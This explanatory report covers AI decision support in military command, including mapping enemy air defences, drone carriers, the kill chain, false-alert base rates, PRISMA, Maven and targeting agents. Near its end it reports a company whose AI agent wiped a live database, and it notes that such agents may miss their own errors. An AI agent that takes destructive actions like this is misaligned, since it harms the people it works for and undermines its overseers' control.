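# Human-machine teaming in military command: AI analysis of enemy defences, drone carriers and the role of the commander

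## Command, drones and decision software: the basic ideas

Human-machine teaming means people sharing a task with partly autonomous machines or software. In military command, the term covers two developments. Headquarters use software to work out where an enemy's radars and missiles are and to draft plans for dealing with them. Engineers are building aircraft, ships and vehicles that carry groups of drones and release them close to where they will work. Both move commanders away from directing each action as it happens and towards judging machine-made advice and setting limits before launch.

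Heavy losses are part of the reason. Ukraine was reportedly losing over 10,000 drones a month in 2023 (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024, *What, Why and When?*). Armed forces that expect such losses want large numbers of cheap machines, since tanks and fighters cost too much to build in quantity. They also want machines that need less steering, because an enemy can jam radio links and directing many drones at once can overload a person.

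In an invented case, the coast example, a commander has to get two dozen drones past a defended coast. Mobile missile launchers somewhere in the hills behind it threaten shipping, and the drones are to find them and attack them within limits she sets. Software in her headquarters combines satellite images, intercepted radio signals and older reports into a map of the coastal defences, and proposes routes. A large carrier aircraft will bring the drones close to the coast and release them beyond the range of its missiles. Once the drones are over land, jamming may cut their radio link.

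### Command, control and the staff

Command means deciding what an operation is for, what matters most in it and how much risk is acceptable. Control means directing the forces that carry it out and correcting them as events unfold. In the coast example, the commander's decision that she can accept losing half the drones but not hitting a village is command, while moving the release forward by ten minutes because the wind has changed is control.

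The same officer often exercises both command and control, and soldiers usually run the two words together. In the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), control is part of command, and commanders and their staffs exercise it by gathering information, passing it on and coordinating what units do. Commanders decide how much control to apply. A river crossing needs a lot, because many units must act in the right order, while a pursuit needs little. Similarly, the drones need more control when they cross the coast than when they search the hills.

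The Army generally prefers mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. It goes back to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who thought that detailed plans lost their value after the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The German army wrote his approach into its regulations in 1888. The argument for it is that nobody at headquarters knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice in a battle.

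The commander's intent keeps such a force working toward the same goal. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates use when orders no longer fit events. The U.S. Army wants it to be no longer than a brief paragraph and plain enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Its manual uses the example of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Their orders no longer applied, but they knew their purpose was to protect an amphibious landing, so small groups attacked whatever enemy positions and telephone lines they came across. Some German reports overstated their number tenfold.

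A drone that has lost its radio link is cut off as the paratroopers were, but it lacks their understanding of the situation. It can follow only the limits that someone wrote into its instructions beforehand. Mission command also depends on trust that soldiers build by training together, and this has no obvious equivalent for software. The Army holds that a commander can delegate authority but never responsibility, a rule it wrote with human subordinates in mind.

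The staff are the officers who work between the commander and the fighting units. They gather information, keep the map current, work out candidate plans and turn the chosen plan into orders. Each complete candidate plan is called a course of action. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that he never wrote an operation order himself, apart from the one paragraph that stated his intention. Armies have mostly adopted decision software for work the staff have always done, such as mapping defences and comparing routes. A commander who gets her picture of the battlefield from a program still makes the decision, but finding out how certain a program's assessment is differs a good deal from asking a colonel she has known for years.

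### Air defences, and why they come first

An integrated air defence system joins radars, missile launchers, aircraft and command posts so that they defend an area together. Air & Space Forces Magazine divides the system's work into air surveillance, battle management and weapons control. Surveillance involves detecting an aircraft, starting a track on it, identifying it, checking whether two radars have detected the same aircraft, and maintaining the track. Battle management means choosing which threats to engage and with which weapons, and weapons control means getting the chosen weapon to its target.

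*Systems of Systems* (Mattes, 2019) opens with a case similar to the coast example, a country some 300 nautical miles on each side with missiles all along its shore. Mattes argues that planners often misunderstand what they face there, because a modern system connects far more than one missile battery and its radar. It also includes fighters, wireless networks and the tools for managing a battle. The links between these parts matter as much as the launchers and are much harder to photograph. If an attacker destroys the radar on the headland, for example, a launcher may still be able to fire using data from another radar well inland.

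Air operations normally begin with these defences because almost everything else depends on getting past them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01, Counterair Operations* (2019) defines suppression as neutralising, destroying or degrading ground-based defences by destructive or disruptive means, so jamming a radar counts as well as bombing it. Suppression can cover a whole theatre, be local (along one route or around one target), or be opportune, as when a crew under threat defends itself. American joint doctrine already used the same division in *JP 3-01.4* (1995). The commander in the coast example needs only local suppression, along one corridor and for as long as the drones take to cross. She still faces a trade-off, because her intelligence officers can no longer listen to a radar once she silences it.

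Suppression failed in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Egyptian missile batteries in Sinai were so effective that the Israeli air force could not do its job with its usual tactics. According to the U.S. Air Force, movement in the air and on the ground essentially stopped for 48 hours. Israeli infantry broke the deadlock by attacking the missile sites on foot.

The 2026 war with Iran shows the benefit of weakening an enemy's defences. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and then slowed down, probably to save long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. Once Iran's defences had weakened, American aircraft could fly with few limitations and use cheaper, more plentiful munitions.

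Weakened defences can still shoot down aircraft. Iran brought down 45 MQ-9s, a large American drone, along with an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack jet, according to Task & Purpose's *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority*. Drones may dominate these losses partly because commanders will send them where they would not send a crew, but the count is still a bad sign for anyone planning to fly drones over a defended coast. Defences can also move after they have been mapped. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* contrasts Iran, where Israel won air superiority in less than four days, with Ukraine, whose crews saved their suppressed air defences from destruction by dispersing and moving them.

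### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, for example, one of the commander's drones might pick up a long vehicle under some trees.

To *find* is to detect something that might be a target. This already depends on a human choice, because commanders have to say in advance what the sensors should look for and which things matter most. To *fix* a possible target, such as a vehicle, the staff turn other sensors on it until they know exactly where it is and whether it is, for example, a launcher or a timber lorry. To *track* it is to keep it in view. If the vehicle drives into a tunnel and the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find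 it again.

The *target* step involves the most tasks and can take the longest. Officers choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it. They check the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed), the law of war, the list of places nobody may strike and the likely harm to civilians. Then they get approval. In the *engage* step, they confirm that the vehicle is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. In the *assess* step, officers use sensors again to check whether the attack had the effect the commander wanted.

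In practice, several steps can run at once, and an armed drone that spots a target itself may find and fix it almost simultaneously. American air planners usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing each day's schedule of missions against targets known beforehand, but for a target that turns up on the day itself, the whole chain may have to fit into minutes. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that this speed leaves staffs less time to pick the right weapon or warn other units, and raises the risk to civilians and the attacking crews.

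*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of one such attack. Saddam Hussein was reportedly seen in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2.48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. Acting quickly on the sighting could not correct it, whether it was wrong or merely out of date.

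### Telling the machines apart

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions but does not itself carry out an attack. Examples include the commander's mapping program and Maven, the American system for picking objects out of imagery. In borderline cases, the classification depends on what happens after the recommendation. A program that sends a target's coordinates straight to a weapon when an officer presses "approve" still only supports a decision, though barely. If it instead sends them unless the officer objects within thirty seconds, the program and weapon together start to resemble a system that carries out attacks itself.

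An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that navigates by itself but only takes photographs does not qualify. A harder case is a drone whose operator marks a particular launcher on a screen, after which the drone steers itself through the last kilometre because jamming has cut the link. In this case, a person selected the target. But if the drone loses sight of the launcher and hits a similar vehicle nearby, it has become an autonomous weapon for that attack, because no person selected that vehicle.

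Human-machine teaming is a much wider term. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) argue that it should include software as well as robots. The broad sense is useful here because the commander in the coast example works with both. Nurkin and Siegel imagine a legged robot that follows a marine across country, carrying water and food. On the broad definition, the robot counts as a teammate because it and the marine share a task. In the preface to the study by Rickli and colleagues, Ladetto asks whether "team" is the right word for a group in which one member has no sense of solidarity, and whether "interaction" or "use" would be more honest. His objection is reasonable, but "team" is now the established word.

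Manned-unmanned teaming is the form of human-machine teaming in which crewed vehicles or units operate together with uncrewed ones. The usual example is the loyal wingman, an uncrewed jet that flies ahead of a crewed fighter and takes its tasks from the pilot (the US Air Force's version is the collaborative combat aircraft). When a crew in a ground station flies one drone with no other unit involved, that is human-machine teaming only. If a nearby fighter pilot starts working with the drone, it is manned-unmanned teaming as well.

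A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, though people often use the word for any large number of drones. The drones in a light show look like a swarm, but they are not one if each follows a preset route and would not react if a neighbour fell. The two dozen drones in the coast example are a swarm only if they divide the search among themselves.

A drone carrier, or mother ship, transports smaller drones and releases them near their area of work. A fighter that leads loyal wingmen is not a carrier if the wingmen took off from a runway themselves. The boundary between a drone carrier and a bomber that launches cruise missiles off a coast is not sharp. The best reason to distinguish them is that a drone may be able to wait, search, take a new task or return, which leaves more to decide before and after its release.

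### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy commonly sort systems by how much control a person has over them. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, no one can step in once it has started. Rickli and colleagues judged in 2024 that people remained in or on the loop for the time being, partly for ethical reasons and partly because AI systems were brittle, prone to surprising failures and open to enemy deception.

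The labels indicate whether a person could intervene, but not what that person knows or how much time there is. An officer is in the loop whether they have forty minutes and three independent images of a launcher or ten seconds and a red square on a screen. People were in the loop throughout the Baghdad strike. A supervisor on the loop whose radio link has failed can only wait. A commander who has spent two days deciding where, when and against what her drones may act is out of the loop when they attack, yet she may have shaped the result far more than the officer who had ten seconds.

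If the force in the coast example follows published American doctrine, humans make decisions at several stages. The commander writes the intent and sets the acceptable risk. Her intelligence officers judge whether the software's map is good enough to show her, and she judges whether to rely on it. She chooses the course of action, though by then the software has discarded a great many signals and possible routes that no officer saw. The carrier's crew decide whether to release the drones or turn back. For attacks planned in advance, the air commander delegates authority to engage to the weapons' operators, who must follow the rules of engagement.

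The launchers are harder to deal with because nobody could schedule attacks on them in advance. For such targets, the U.S. Air Force wants attack authority to rest with whichever command post has the best information about the situation and direct communications with the weapon's operator. Beyond the coast, there may be no communications. In that case, either the drones hold their fire or a person has to make the last human decision about an attack before the carrier releases them.

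## How software builds a picture of enemy air defences

The coastal map the commander consults before releasing her drones consists mostly of educated guesses. Each entry gives an object's type (such as a launcher or radar), its position, when a sensor last detected it, and an estimate of how likely the identification is to be right. Ukraine and the United States have both used such software in war in 2026. There is little public evidence of how often its entries are right, and the best-known measurements date from before 2025.

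### From sensors to a map entry

Programs like this take in roughly four sorts of material. Satellites and drones supply images, some from ordinary cameras and some from imaging radars, which work at night and through cloud. Receivers on aircraft, ships and satellites pick up the enemy's radar beams. Agents, prisoners and intercepted conversations supply reports in words. Records of earlier missions show where aircraft met missiles or jamming.

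These sources are worth combining because they go wrong in different ways. A photograph can locate a vehicle to within a few metres, but only at the moment the photograph was taken. A radar's signal can reveal its model, because models differ in frequency and pulse pattern, and it shows that the radar was switched on. However, a single receiver usually gets only the signal's direction. Analysts need bearings from several places to work out the radar's position, and the estimate may still be off by kilometres.

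The software then searches the images for objects of interest. Engineers train a neural network on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled it, adjusting the network until its own boxes and labels mostly match. Given a new picture, the network produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. Someone must choose the score above which a box becomes an alert. A lower threshold catches more launchers but also produces more false alerts, such as timber lorries mistaken for launchers.

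The Insider's *General AI*, an account of the Ukrainian military's use of AI, describes the Hornet, an attack drone whose software compares camera images with reference images of equipment. The software can recognise a vehicle by its size, the tracks it leaves, the Russian military's black number plates, and painted V and Z markings. Some of these features are hard to change, but a crew can paint over a Z in a few minutes.

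The software then works out which reports concern the same object, a step called matching. Suppose a photograph from 9 o'clock shows a vehicle that looks like a launcher beside a barn, and at 9.20 several receivers place a radar somewhere within two kilometres of that barn. The radar and the launcher might belong to one battery or be unrelated. A matching program compares the distance between two reported positions with the likely error in each. It also checks whether the types of equipment are compatible and whether one vehicle could have driven from the first position to the second in the time. The program can wrongly merge two launchers, which removes one from the map, or count one launcher twice, which shows the commander a threat that does not exist.

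Repeated reports cause a subtler error. Suppose an analyst writes up a satellite picture, another headquarters summarises her report, and a third forwards the summary. Unless the software tracks the original source of each report, it will count one picture as three sightings and assign too much confidence to the result. Human staffs make this mistake too, but a program that collects reports from many sources has more chances to make it.

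The commander sees a symbol with a confidence score and an age. The score deserves some suspicion, because a network's 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if about nine in ten objects with that score are what the label says. Engineers call scores that meet this condition calibrated. Checking calibration requires finding out what was really at each site, which is easy on a test range and often impossible behind enemy lines.

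### Why most alerts can be false

In an invented example, the software examines 10,000 coastal sites where a launcher could stand, 50 of which hold one. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the sites without one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a launcher | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other sites | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |

The commander gets roughly 145 alerts, of which 45, or about 31%, are right. The detector is rarely wrong about any one site, but so many sites are empty that even a 1% error rate produces about twice as many false alerts as real ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem. The detector gives the correct answer for about 99% of the sites, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.5%.

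The same result can be calculated using odds, which also make it easy to add a second sensor. Before any alert, the odds that a given site holds a launcher are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alert is 90 times as likely at a site with a launcher as at one without (90% against 1%), so it raises the odds to 90 to 199, which is the same 31% chance. If a second sensor with the same error rates independently flags the site, the odds rise by another factor of 90, and the chance of a real launcher reaches almost 98%. However, only 81% of launchers will trigger both sensors, so a commander who requires confirmation will miss nine or ten of the 50, compared with five when using one sensor.

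This holds only if the sources are independent. Two cameras that are confused by the same sort of farm machinery are not independent, and two reports of the same photograph are even less so. Narrowing the search also improves the alerts. If analysts can rule out 9,000 of the sites as too steep or too far from a road, the same detector produces fewer than ten false alerts, and about 83% of its alerts are right. But the search will then miss any enemy crew that has found a way up one of the steep tracks.

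### How quickly a position goes out of date

A mobile launcher that the software has correctly identified may have left by the time the drones arrive. One simple way to describe this is with a half-life, as in radioactive decay. If the half-life is six hours, half the launchers will still be where the sensor found them six hours later. The chance that a launcher is still there after *t* hours is 0.5 to the power *t*/6, which gives 71% after three hours, 25% after twelve and 6% after a day.

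An old alert can be wrong because it was false to begin with or because the launcher has since moved, and these risks combine. An alert from the detector above had a 31% chance of being right when the satellite passed over. If a launcher was there, the chance that it is still there twelve hours later is 25%. The chance that the alert still marks a launcher is therefore 25% of 31%, or about 8%, though its symbol on the map may look the same.

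Some launchers move much more often than others. Some guard a port for months, while others drive off as soon as they have fired. If half of them never move and half move every hour or so, about half of the recorded positions will still be correct after twelve hours, but giving each launcher a 25% chance of still being there would be wrong for every one. A better program would use different rates for different types of launcher and situations, though somebody would have to learn those rates by watching an enemy who may change habits. An old position also remains of some use, because a launcher can have gone only as far as its speed and the roads allow.

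The software must also measure the age of a sighting from the time the sensor observed the object. A database may record only when somebody last edited the entry, so an officer who corrects the spelling of a village can make a month-old sighting look recent. Outdated records are at issue in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, in Iran.

### PRISMA in Ukraine

In May 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, let a CNN crew film one of its units launching long-range drones at targets in Russia. The report was broadcast on 28 May (CNN, 2026). The correspondent, Nick Paton Walsh, described a wave of 200 attack drones that night, potentially 20 of them from the site he was visiting. On the unit's screens he saw dozens of Ukrainian drones inside Russia, and targets he called "AI-powered" flashing up faster than the eye could read.

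The American data-analysis company Palantir developed the software, which is called PRISMA. According to The Insider, nobody says the name in the video, but it appears in the upper left-hand corner of several maps. Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* credits CNN with the most widely repeated account of how PRISMA works. According to that account, PRISMA analyses where the Russians intercepted earlier drones, which areas their radars covered, how active their defences were and which routes previous waves took. It then identifies possible gaps and calculates alternative routes. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that PRISMA also uses satellite images, radio and radar reconnaissance, and telemetry, the data that a drone sends back about its own flight.

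If this is right, PRISMA does more than search images, because it also uses each raid to measure the defences. A drone that crosses a district unharmed is weak evidence that the district is poorly defended, and one that disappears is somewhat stronger evidence that it is well defended. Some of the coverage calls this learning, but the published descriptions are consistent both with engineers retraining a model on each night's results and with the program only adding new records and recalculating its routes.

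Several of the most striking claims come only from the people who run the system. The unit's commander, callsign "Vector", told CNN that the operation has no common centre and uses dozens of sites, and that the software lets it work with thousands of drones. He had good reasons to want Russia to believe both claims. His phrase is also vaguer than some retellings of it. RBC-Ukraine's *ГУР показало, як за допомогою софту Palantir зі ШІ завдає ударів* describes the AI itself as controlling thousands of drones at once, but "working with" thousands could just as well mean planning their routes beforehand or following them on a map. CNN's figure for an actual night was 200 drones.

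Even less evidence supports the theory that PRISMA is a layer on top of Gotham, Palantir's older intelligence platform. The Insider traces the theory to a pro-war Russian Telegram channel.

Successful strikes are not enough to show how good the map is. According to The Insider, Ukrainian forces have regularly reported hits on targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front since March 2026. But Ukraine also sends drones in large numbers and mixes in hundreds of decoys, so some drones in a wave of 200 might get through even with a poor map. Khomenko reports no comparison between losses on routes the software chose and losses on routes officers chose without it, which would be needed to separate the map's effect from that of numbers and decoys.

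Long flights make ageing data a serious problem. According to CNN, Vector's unit flies the Liutyi, a drone that can carry a large payload over 1,200 miles. At 120 miles an hour, the speed CNN gives for drones launched with jet boosters, such a flight would take ten hours. With the invented half-life of six hours, fewer than a third of the positions on the map at take-off would still be correct when the drone arrived. The defences around a refinery probably move much less than that, because the refinery is fixed, but operators would still have reason to update routes while the drones are in the air.

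### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's first software picked out people and vehicles in footage from the campaign against Islamic State. Google supplied some of the image recognition, but chose in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees objected. Palantir became the main contractor for the later Maven Smart System, which shows the software's detections on a shared map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces.

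The Maven Smart System now fuses more than 150 data inputs, meaning that it applies the matching described above across all of them. A vehicle in a satellite image, a radar signal and a written report can therefore end up as one symbol. The number of inputs is a better indication of engineering effort than of reliability, since several may repeat the same satellite picture.

NDTV's *What Is Palantir's PRISMA* reports that the Pentagon used Maven before the strikes on Tehran of 28 February 2026 to sift satellite imagery and drone footage and to generate more than a thousand strike options. It also says Maven runs on Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. This is probably too simple, because Claude is a language model, suited to searching reports and drafting text, and Maven's object detectors are several years older than Claude.

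Maven has moved past the experimental stage. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought its own version. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, had ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, a status that gives it a regular place in the budget. These decisions show that senior officials find the system useful, but they are poor evidence of how often the objects it labels as launchers really are launchers.

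### Getting the picture to the crews

Pilots cannot always see a good map of enemy air defences, because much of the best American intelligence is Top Secret and the equipment in a cockpit may be cleared only for Secret, the level below. Before the information can go to the crew, somebody has to remove anything that would reveal how the United States obtained it.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee on 12 May 2026 that his staff had automated the delivery of intelligence to cockpits and drone ground stations on the first day of the war with Iran (Operation Epic Fury). He said this used to take people 20 to 30 minutes. With the AI tools it took two or three seconds, and people supervised the process without handling every message (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

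Those minutes matter more for some threats than for others. If a parked launcher's known position has a half-life of six hours, a half-hour delay still leaves a 94% chance that the position is correct. Delay matters more when a radar has just come on, because an aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour covers 100 miles in half an hour but only about 300 yards in three seconds. The crew may be inside the missile's range before the older process produces a warning. The claimed mechanism is therefore plausible, and it would help even if the AI contributed nothing to finding the threat.

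Conley also said that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. He told the senators that his command had data indicating this, but in the remarks Seck quotes, he did not say how many aircraft or how anyone had counted them. Such a count would be difficult because a crew that turned away after a warning might have come home safely anyway, if the missile had missed or never been fired. The usual solution is to compare loss rates before and after a tool arrives, but this one was in use from the first day, so there is no earlier period to compare.

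Losses in the war do not obviously support him either. Task & Purpose counted 45 MQ-9s brought down by Iran, and the MQ-9 was the one type of aircraft he named as at risk. Iran might have shot down more without the tool. His claim is best read as the considered opinion of a commander who has seen classified figures and was also speaking to the people who approve his budget.

Speed also carries risks. If the software removes a source that people would have kept, a crew may receive a position without knowing whether it came from three sensors or a single informant. If it keeps a secret detail that people would have removed, that detail reaches the cockpit within three seconds. Conley's supervisors could notice a pattern of such errors, but could hardly catch each one as it happens.

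### Decoys and silent radars

The failures described so far would occur even if the enemy did nothing to counter the software. But air-defence crews have hidden from cameras and receivers for decades, and many of their methods work on a neural network for the same reason they work on a person.

Decoys are the most familiar way to fool image analysis. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A copy only has to look right from above, at the resolution of the enemy's camera. In laboratory tests, researchers have also confused image detectors with printed patterns that would not fool a person.

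Good decoys undo much of the benefit of a second sensor. In the example with 10,000 sites, two independent sensors raised the share of correct alerts to almost 98%. If 20 of the empty sites instead held decoys that looked just like launchers to both sensors, about 16 of them would pass both checks, and the share would fall to roughly 70%. A third sensor of the same type would not help much. A sensor that measures something the decoy lacks, such as the heat of a running engine, would help, but only until the enemy added a heat source to the decoy.

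Attackers also use airborne decoys to confuse air defences. Vector told CNN that his unit had sent hundreds of them into Russia, some empty and some carrying a small charge that could still destroy an air-defence system. The unit also claimed that its jet-powered drone seems to look like a rocket on Russian radar. Russia has used decoys too. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, from earlier in the war, describes a Ukrainian sharpshooter who could not tell armed drones from decoys in flight and found that one he had seen was stuffed with rags and foam. Another type of Russian decoy carried a camera with a live feed, which located Ukrainian air defences and relayed the information just before the drone was destroyed. Defenders who shoot at every drone therefore help the enemy locate them, but if they hold their fire they may let a warhead through.

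A receiver can detect a radar only while it is transmitting. Suppose receivers located a radar behind the coast last Tuesday and have detected nothing since. The radar may have moved or broken down, or its crew may be keeping it off until there is a target worth shooting at. The receivers can't distinguish between these cases. Fading old signals from the map is sensible for launchers that move, but software that does this will also gradually remove a radar whose crew is waiting. Serbian crews kept their radars off for much of the 1999 Kosovo war, and their mobile missiles remained a threat to NATO pilots until the end of the 78-day campaign.

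Suppression makes the picture harder to interpret, because a radar that is jammed, or switched off by a crew that fears attack, is as quiet as a destroyed one. A staff that measures its success by the number of signals may therefore report that the corridor is safe when the radars there have only gone quiet. An enemy can also add false signals, for example with a trailer-mounted transmitter that copies a radar's pulses and so appears on the map as a radar. If the software matches it with a wooden launcher nearby, the two fakes will appear to confirm each other.

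### Unfamiliar ground

A detector learns from the pictures its engineers have, and Ukraine has an unusually large collection. According to The Insider, the Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds around 5 million labelled frames, mostly from the country's own battlefield network, and they include air-defence systems as well as tanks, artillery and infantry. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that companies can also train and validate their algorithms in the Dataroom, a secure environment built with Palantir. By May 2026 more than 100 companies were training over 80 models there, mainly to detect and intercept objects in the air.

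Validation on such data shows how well a model performs on that front, with those cameras and in the seasons recorded. It is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a rocky coast where the launchers are a different make and stand under pines. Five million frames can also contain less variety than the number suggests, since consecutive frames of one video show nearly the same scene. If some of them are in the training set and their neighbours are in the test set, the model will score well partly because it has trained on nearly identical images.

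In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force told Defense One about an experimental target-recognition program whose accuracy dropped sharply when conditions changed. Engineers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. With the second sensor, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but gave its confidence as 90%. A commander who saw a confidence of 25% would know to send another drone, so the overconfidence is more alarming than the error rate.

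In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven software. Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then. The figures cover tanks rather than missile launchers. They also leave out how often Maven mistook other objects, such as tractors, for tanks, and without that number readers can't tell whether most of its alerts were false.

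More recent public figures tend not to measure how well software maps air defences. Ukraine raised its interception rate for Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia uses, from 83% to 91% within six months, according to The Insider, but that rate reflects the guns, missiles and interceptors that brought the drones down as well as any contribution from software. To show how good its mapping was, a defence ministry would have to publish how many launchers the software found and missed, how many false alerts it gave, and in what terrain and weather. Ministries understandably withhold this data because it would also show the enemy where to hide, but outsiders then have little evidence for judging the software.

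### Routes nobody has flown

Records of earlier missions can also mislead when few drones have flown a route. If the enemy has shot down ten of the 100 drones sent up one valley and none of the three sent up the next, a program that ranks routes by recorded losses will prefer the second valley. But even if the defences there shot down half the drones that flew over them, all three would survive one time in eight. The 100 flights give a far more reliable estimate of the loss rate in the first valley than the three flights give for the second.

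A well-designed program would display that uncertainty, and might even treat a valley without any flights as dangerous until shown otherwise. But planners would then keep choosing the routes they know, and the records would never cover the others. Someone has to accept the risk of looking elsewhere, whether with a satellite, a reconnaissance flight or some of the drones.

The records can also be wrong about what happened. When a drone goes silent over a forest, the software has only its last reported position. A missile may have hit it there, jamming may have cut the link while it flew on for another 50 kilometres, or its engine may have failed. If the program counts every loss as an interception, it will mark air defences in places where engines failed. Records of successful flights also become less reliable, partly because the enemy tracks where drones got through and may move a launcher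 into the gap within days.

Unlike Vector, the commander in the coast example has no interceptions to learn from, because nobody has sent drones across her coast before. Her map shows an empty stretch of hills north of the headland, and the proposed route runs through it. Before she accepts the route, she needs her intelligence officers to tell her whether sensors have searched those hills and found nothing, or whether nobody has looked.

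## How software turns the picture into options for the commander

A commander with a good map of the coastal defences still has to decide what to do about them. A planning tool takes her goals, the forces available, the limits she has set and an estimate of the enemy, which here is the map, including its errors. It then generates, scores and ranks possible courses of action. The newest tools do this in seconds, but it is much less clear that commanders who use them make better decisions.

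### From a goal to a ranked list

The US Air Force has broken command into more than 50 decision points, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes three of them, which cover most of what a planning tool does. The tool works out which actions are possible against an object, ranks the weapons or other means for each action, and then adds the support the chosen weapon needs.

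Suppose the map shows a launcher beside a barn. The commander's force could attack it, jam its radar or watch it. For an attack, the tool might rank two small drones above a missile from a ship, because the drones can check the target again before they strike. It then adds a release point for the carrier, jamming of the headland radar while the drones cross, and a satellite pass to check the result. Repeating this for every launcher and every sensible combination produces hundreds of plans.

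Maven covers part of this sequence. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can select a target the software has detected, see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and compare them by measures such as time to strike.

### Optimisers, simulations and language models

An optimiser searches for the plan with the highest score that breaks none of the limits. Suppose four drones are available for two possible launchers. The map gives the first a 90% chance of being real and the second a 30% chance, and each drone has a 50% chance of destroying a real launcher. Sending all four drones at the first launcher destroys 0.84 launchers on average. Splitting them evenly destroys 0.90, and sending three at the first and one at the second destroys 0.94, the best result. An officer could work that out on paper, but there are about 39 million ways to divide two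 dozen identical drones among ten launchers, even before considering routes or timing. If the map's probabilities are wrong, the optimiser may choose a poor plan.

A simulation tests an existing plan. In each run the program randomly sets whether a launcher has moved, whether jamming cuts a link and so on, and after a thousand runs the staff can see how widely the results vary. Two plans might both destroy five launchers on average, though one nearly always destroys four to six while the other destroys either ten or none. If a convoy is due tomorrow, the commander would probably want the first. But if the simulated enemy never switches its radars off to hide them, any plan that relies on detecting radars will look better than it is.

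A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can draft a plan in words from a written statement of the commander's intent, so it can work with goals that nobody has turned into numbers. The plan can read well and still contain errors, such as a drone range twice the real figure. An agent is a language model that can run other programs, such as a database search or a simulation, and use the results to choose its next step.

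The US Army has a testbed, COA-GPT, for this sort of planning. One of its researchers, Marathe, regards communicating intent to machines across a scattered team as a major scientific hurdle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Leaders can show what they mean by drawing on a shared map. The difficulty remains when an optimiser does the arithmetic, because the language model still has to translate "protect the shipping" into something the optimiser can count.

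Language models may also come to play the enemy in wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior Air Force official predicted on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform military wargames in the coming years. If the same model writes the plan and plays the opponent, it may miss the same countermove in both roles.

### Agents that look for targets

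In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* names Palantir and Lumbra as key contractors. The regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project. The U.S. Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

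On that description, Agent Network is a decision-support system. But "select" is ambiguous. If the agents find 500 possible targets and show a commander five, they have done much of the selecting before she chooses.

Defense One also cites a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Some tasks need more operations than that, so Sikka concludes that the model cannot do them reliably, however good its training. The argument is weaker against an agent that passes hard calculations to an ordinary program, although the model may still give the program the wrong problem.

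The practical worries in the article seem more pressing. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, says he has seen such systems do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. But he also points to a company whose agent wiped a live database, and warns that agents may fail to detect their own mistakes. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but admitted that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. After a bad recommendation, investigators would need to know which agent produced it, from which data and under whose instructions, and a headquarters with hundreds of home-made agents may not have those records.

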